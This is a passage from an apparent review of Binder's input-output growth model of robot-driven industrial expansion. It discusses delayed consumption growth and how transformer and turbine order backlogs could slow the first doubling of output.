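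Consumption in the model can't rise at once, either. Several sectors already send consumers everything they produce beyond what industry needs, so they have to expand before they can supply more to both households and new factories. Binder therefore has to delay consumption growth by a year. Living standards would stand still for a while during an investment boom, which is one reason to doubt that a democracy would choose the top row of the table.

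The starting date also affects these results. The model begins with mature automation and investors ready to spend. Real investors might hesitate, and the first robot builders would still be learning, which would add time. But companies may have built many more machine-tool plants and power stations by the time such robots exist, which would shorten the first doubling. Binder doesn't estimate either effect.

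### Order books

A company that orders a large power transformer may wait several years for it, although making one takes about three months. Binder gives each sector its own delay, and for transformers he counts the three months of production time but leaves out the time spent waiting in the queue. He treats aircraft, turbines and ships the same way.

This is reasonable for balanced growth. The number of transformers made depends on the size of the transformer plants, and the model already accounts for expanding those plants. The queue determines who gets the transformers. It also ties up few resources, since the steel for a transformer ordered three years ahead can be used for something else until the manufacturer is ready to start.

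In the first years, though, a long queue is a sign that the model may overestimate spare capacity. Plants with long queues are usually already making as much as they can with their workers and equipment. The 71-sector tables group transformers with motors, batteries and household appliances, so the planner can in effect use a washing-machine factory's idle hours to make transformers.

Suppose transformer makers have three years of orders on their books, and it takes them a year to double their capacity. They fill a third of those orders in the first year and the rest in the second, so a new order reaches the front of the queue after two years instead of three. A robot company could get its transformers sooner by buying another customer's place, but the grid as a whole would receive no more transformers in the first year than it does now.

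Electricity is the slowest sector in the model even without such shortages, so a shortage of transformers or turbines would probably delay the first doubling more than a shortage of most other goods. A half-year average delay could therefore be too short for the early years, even if it is right for later ones. The second doubling should be delayed much less, because transformer and turbine makers will have had about four years to build new plants by then.
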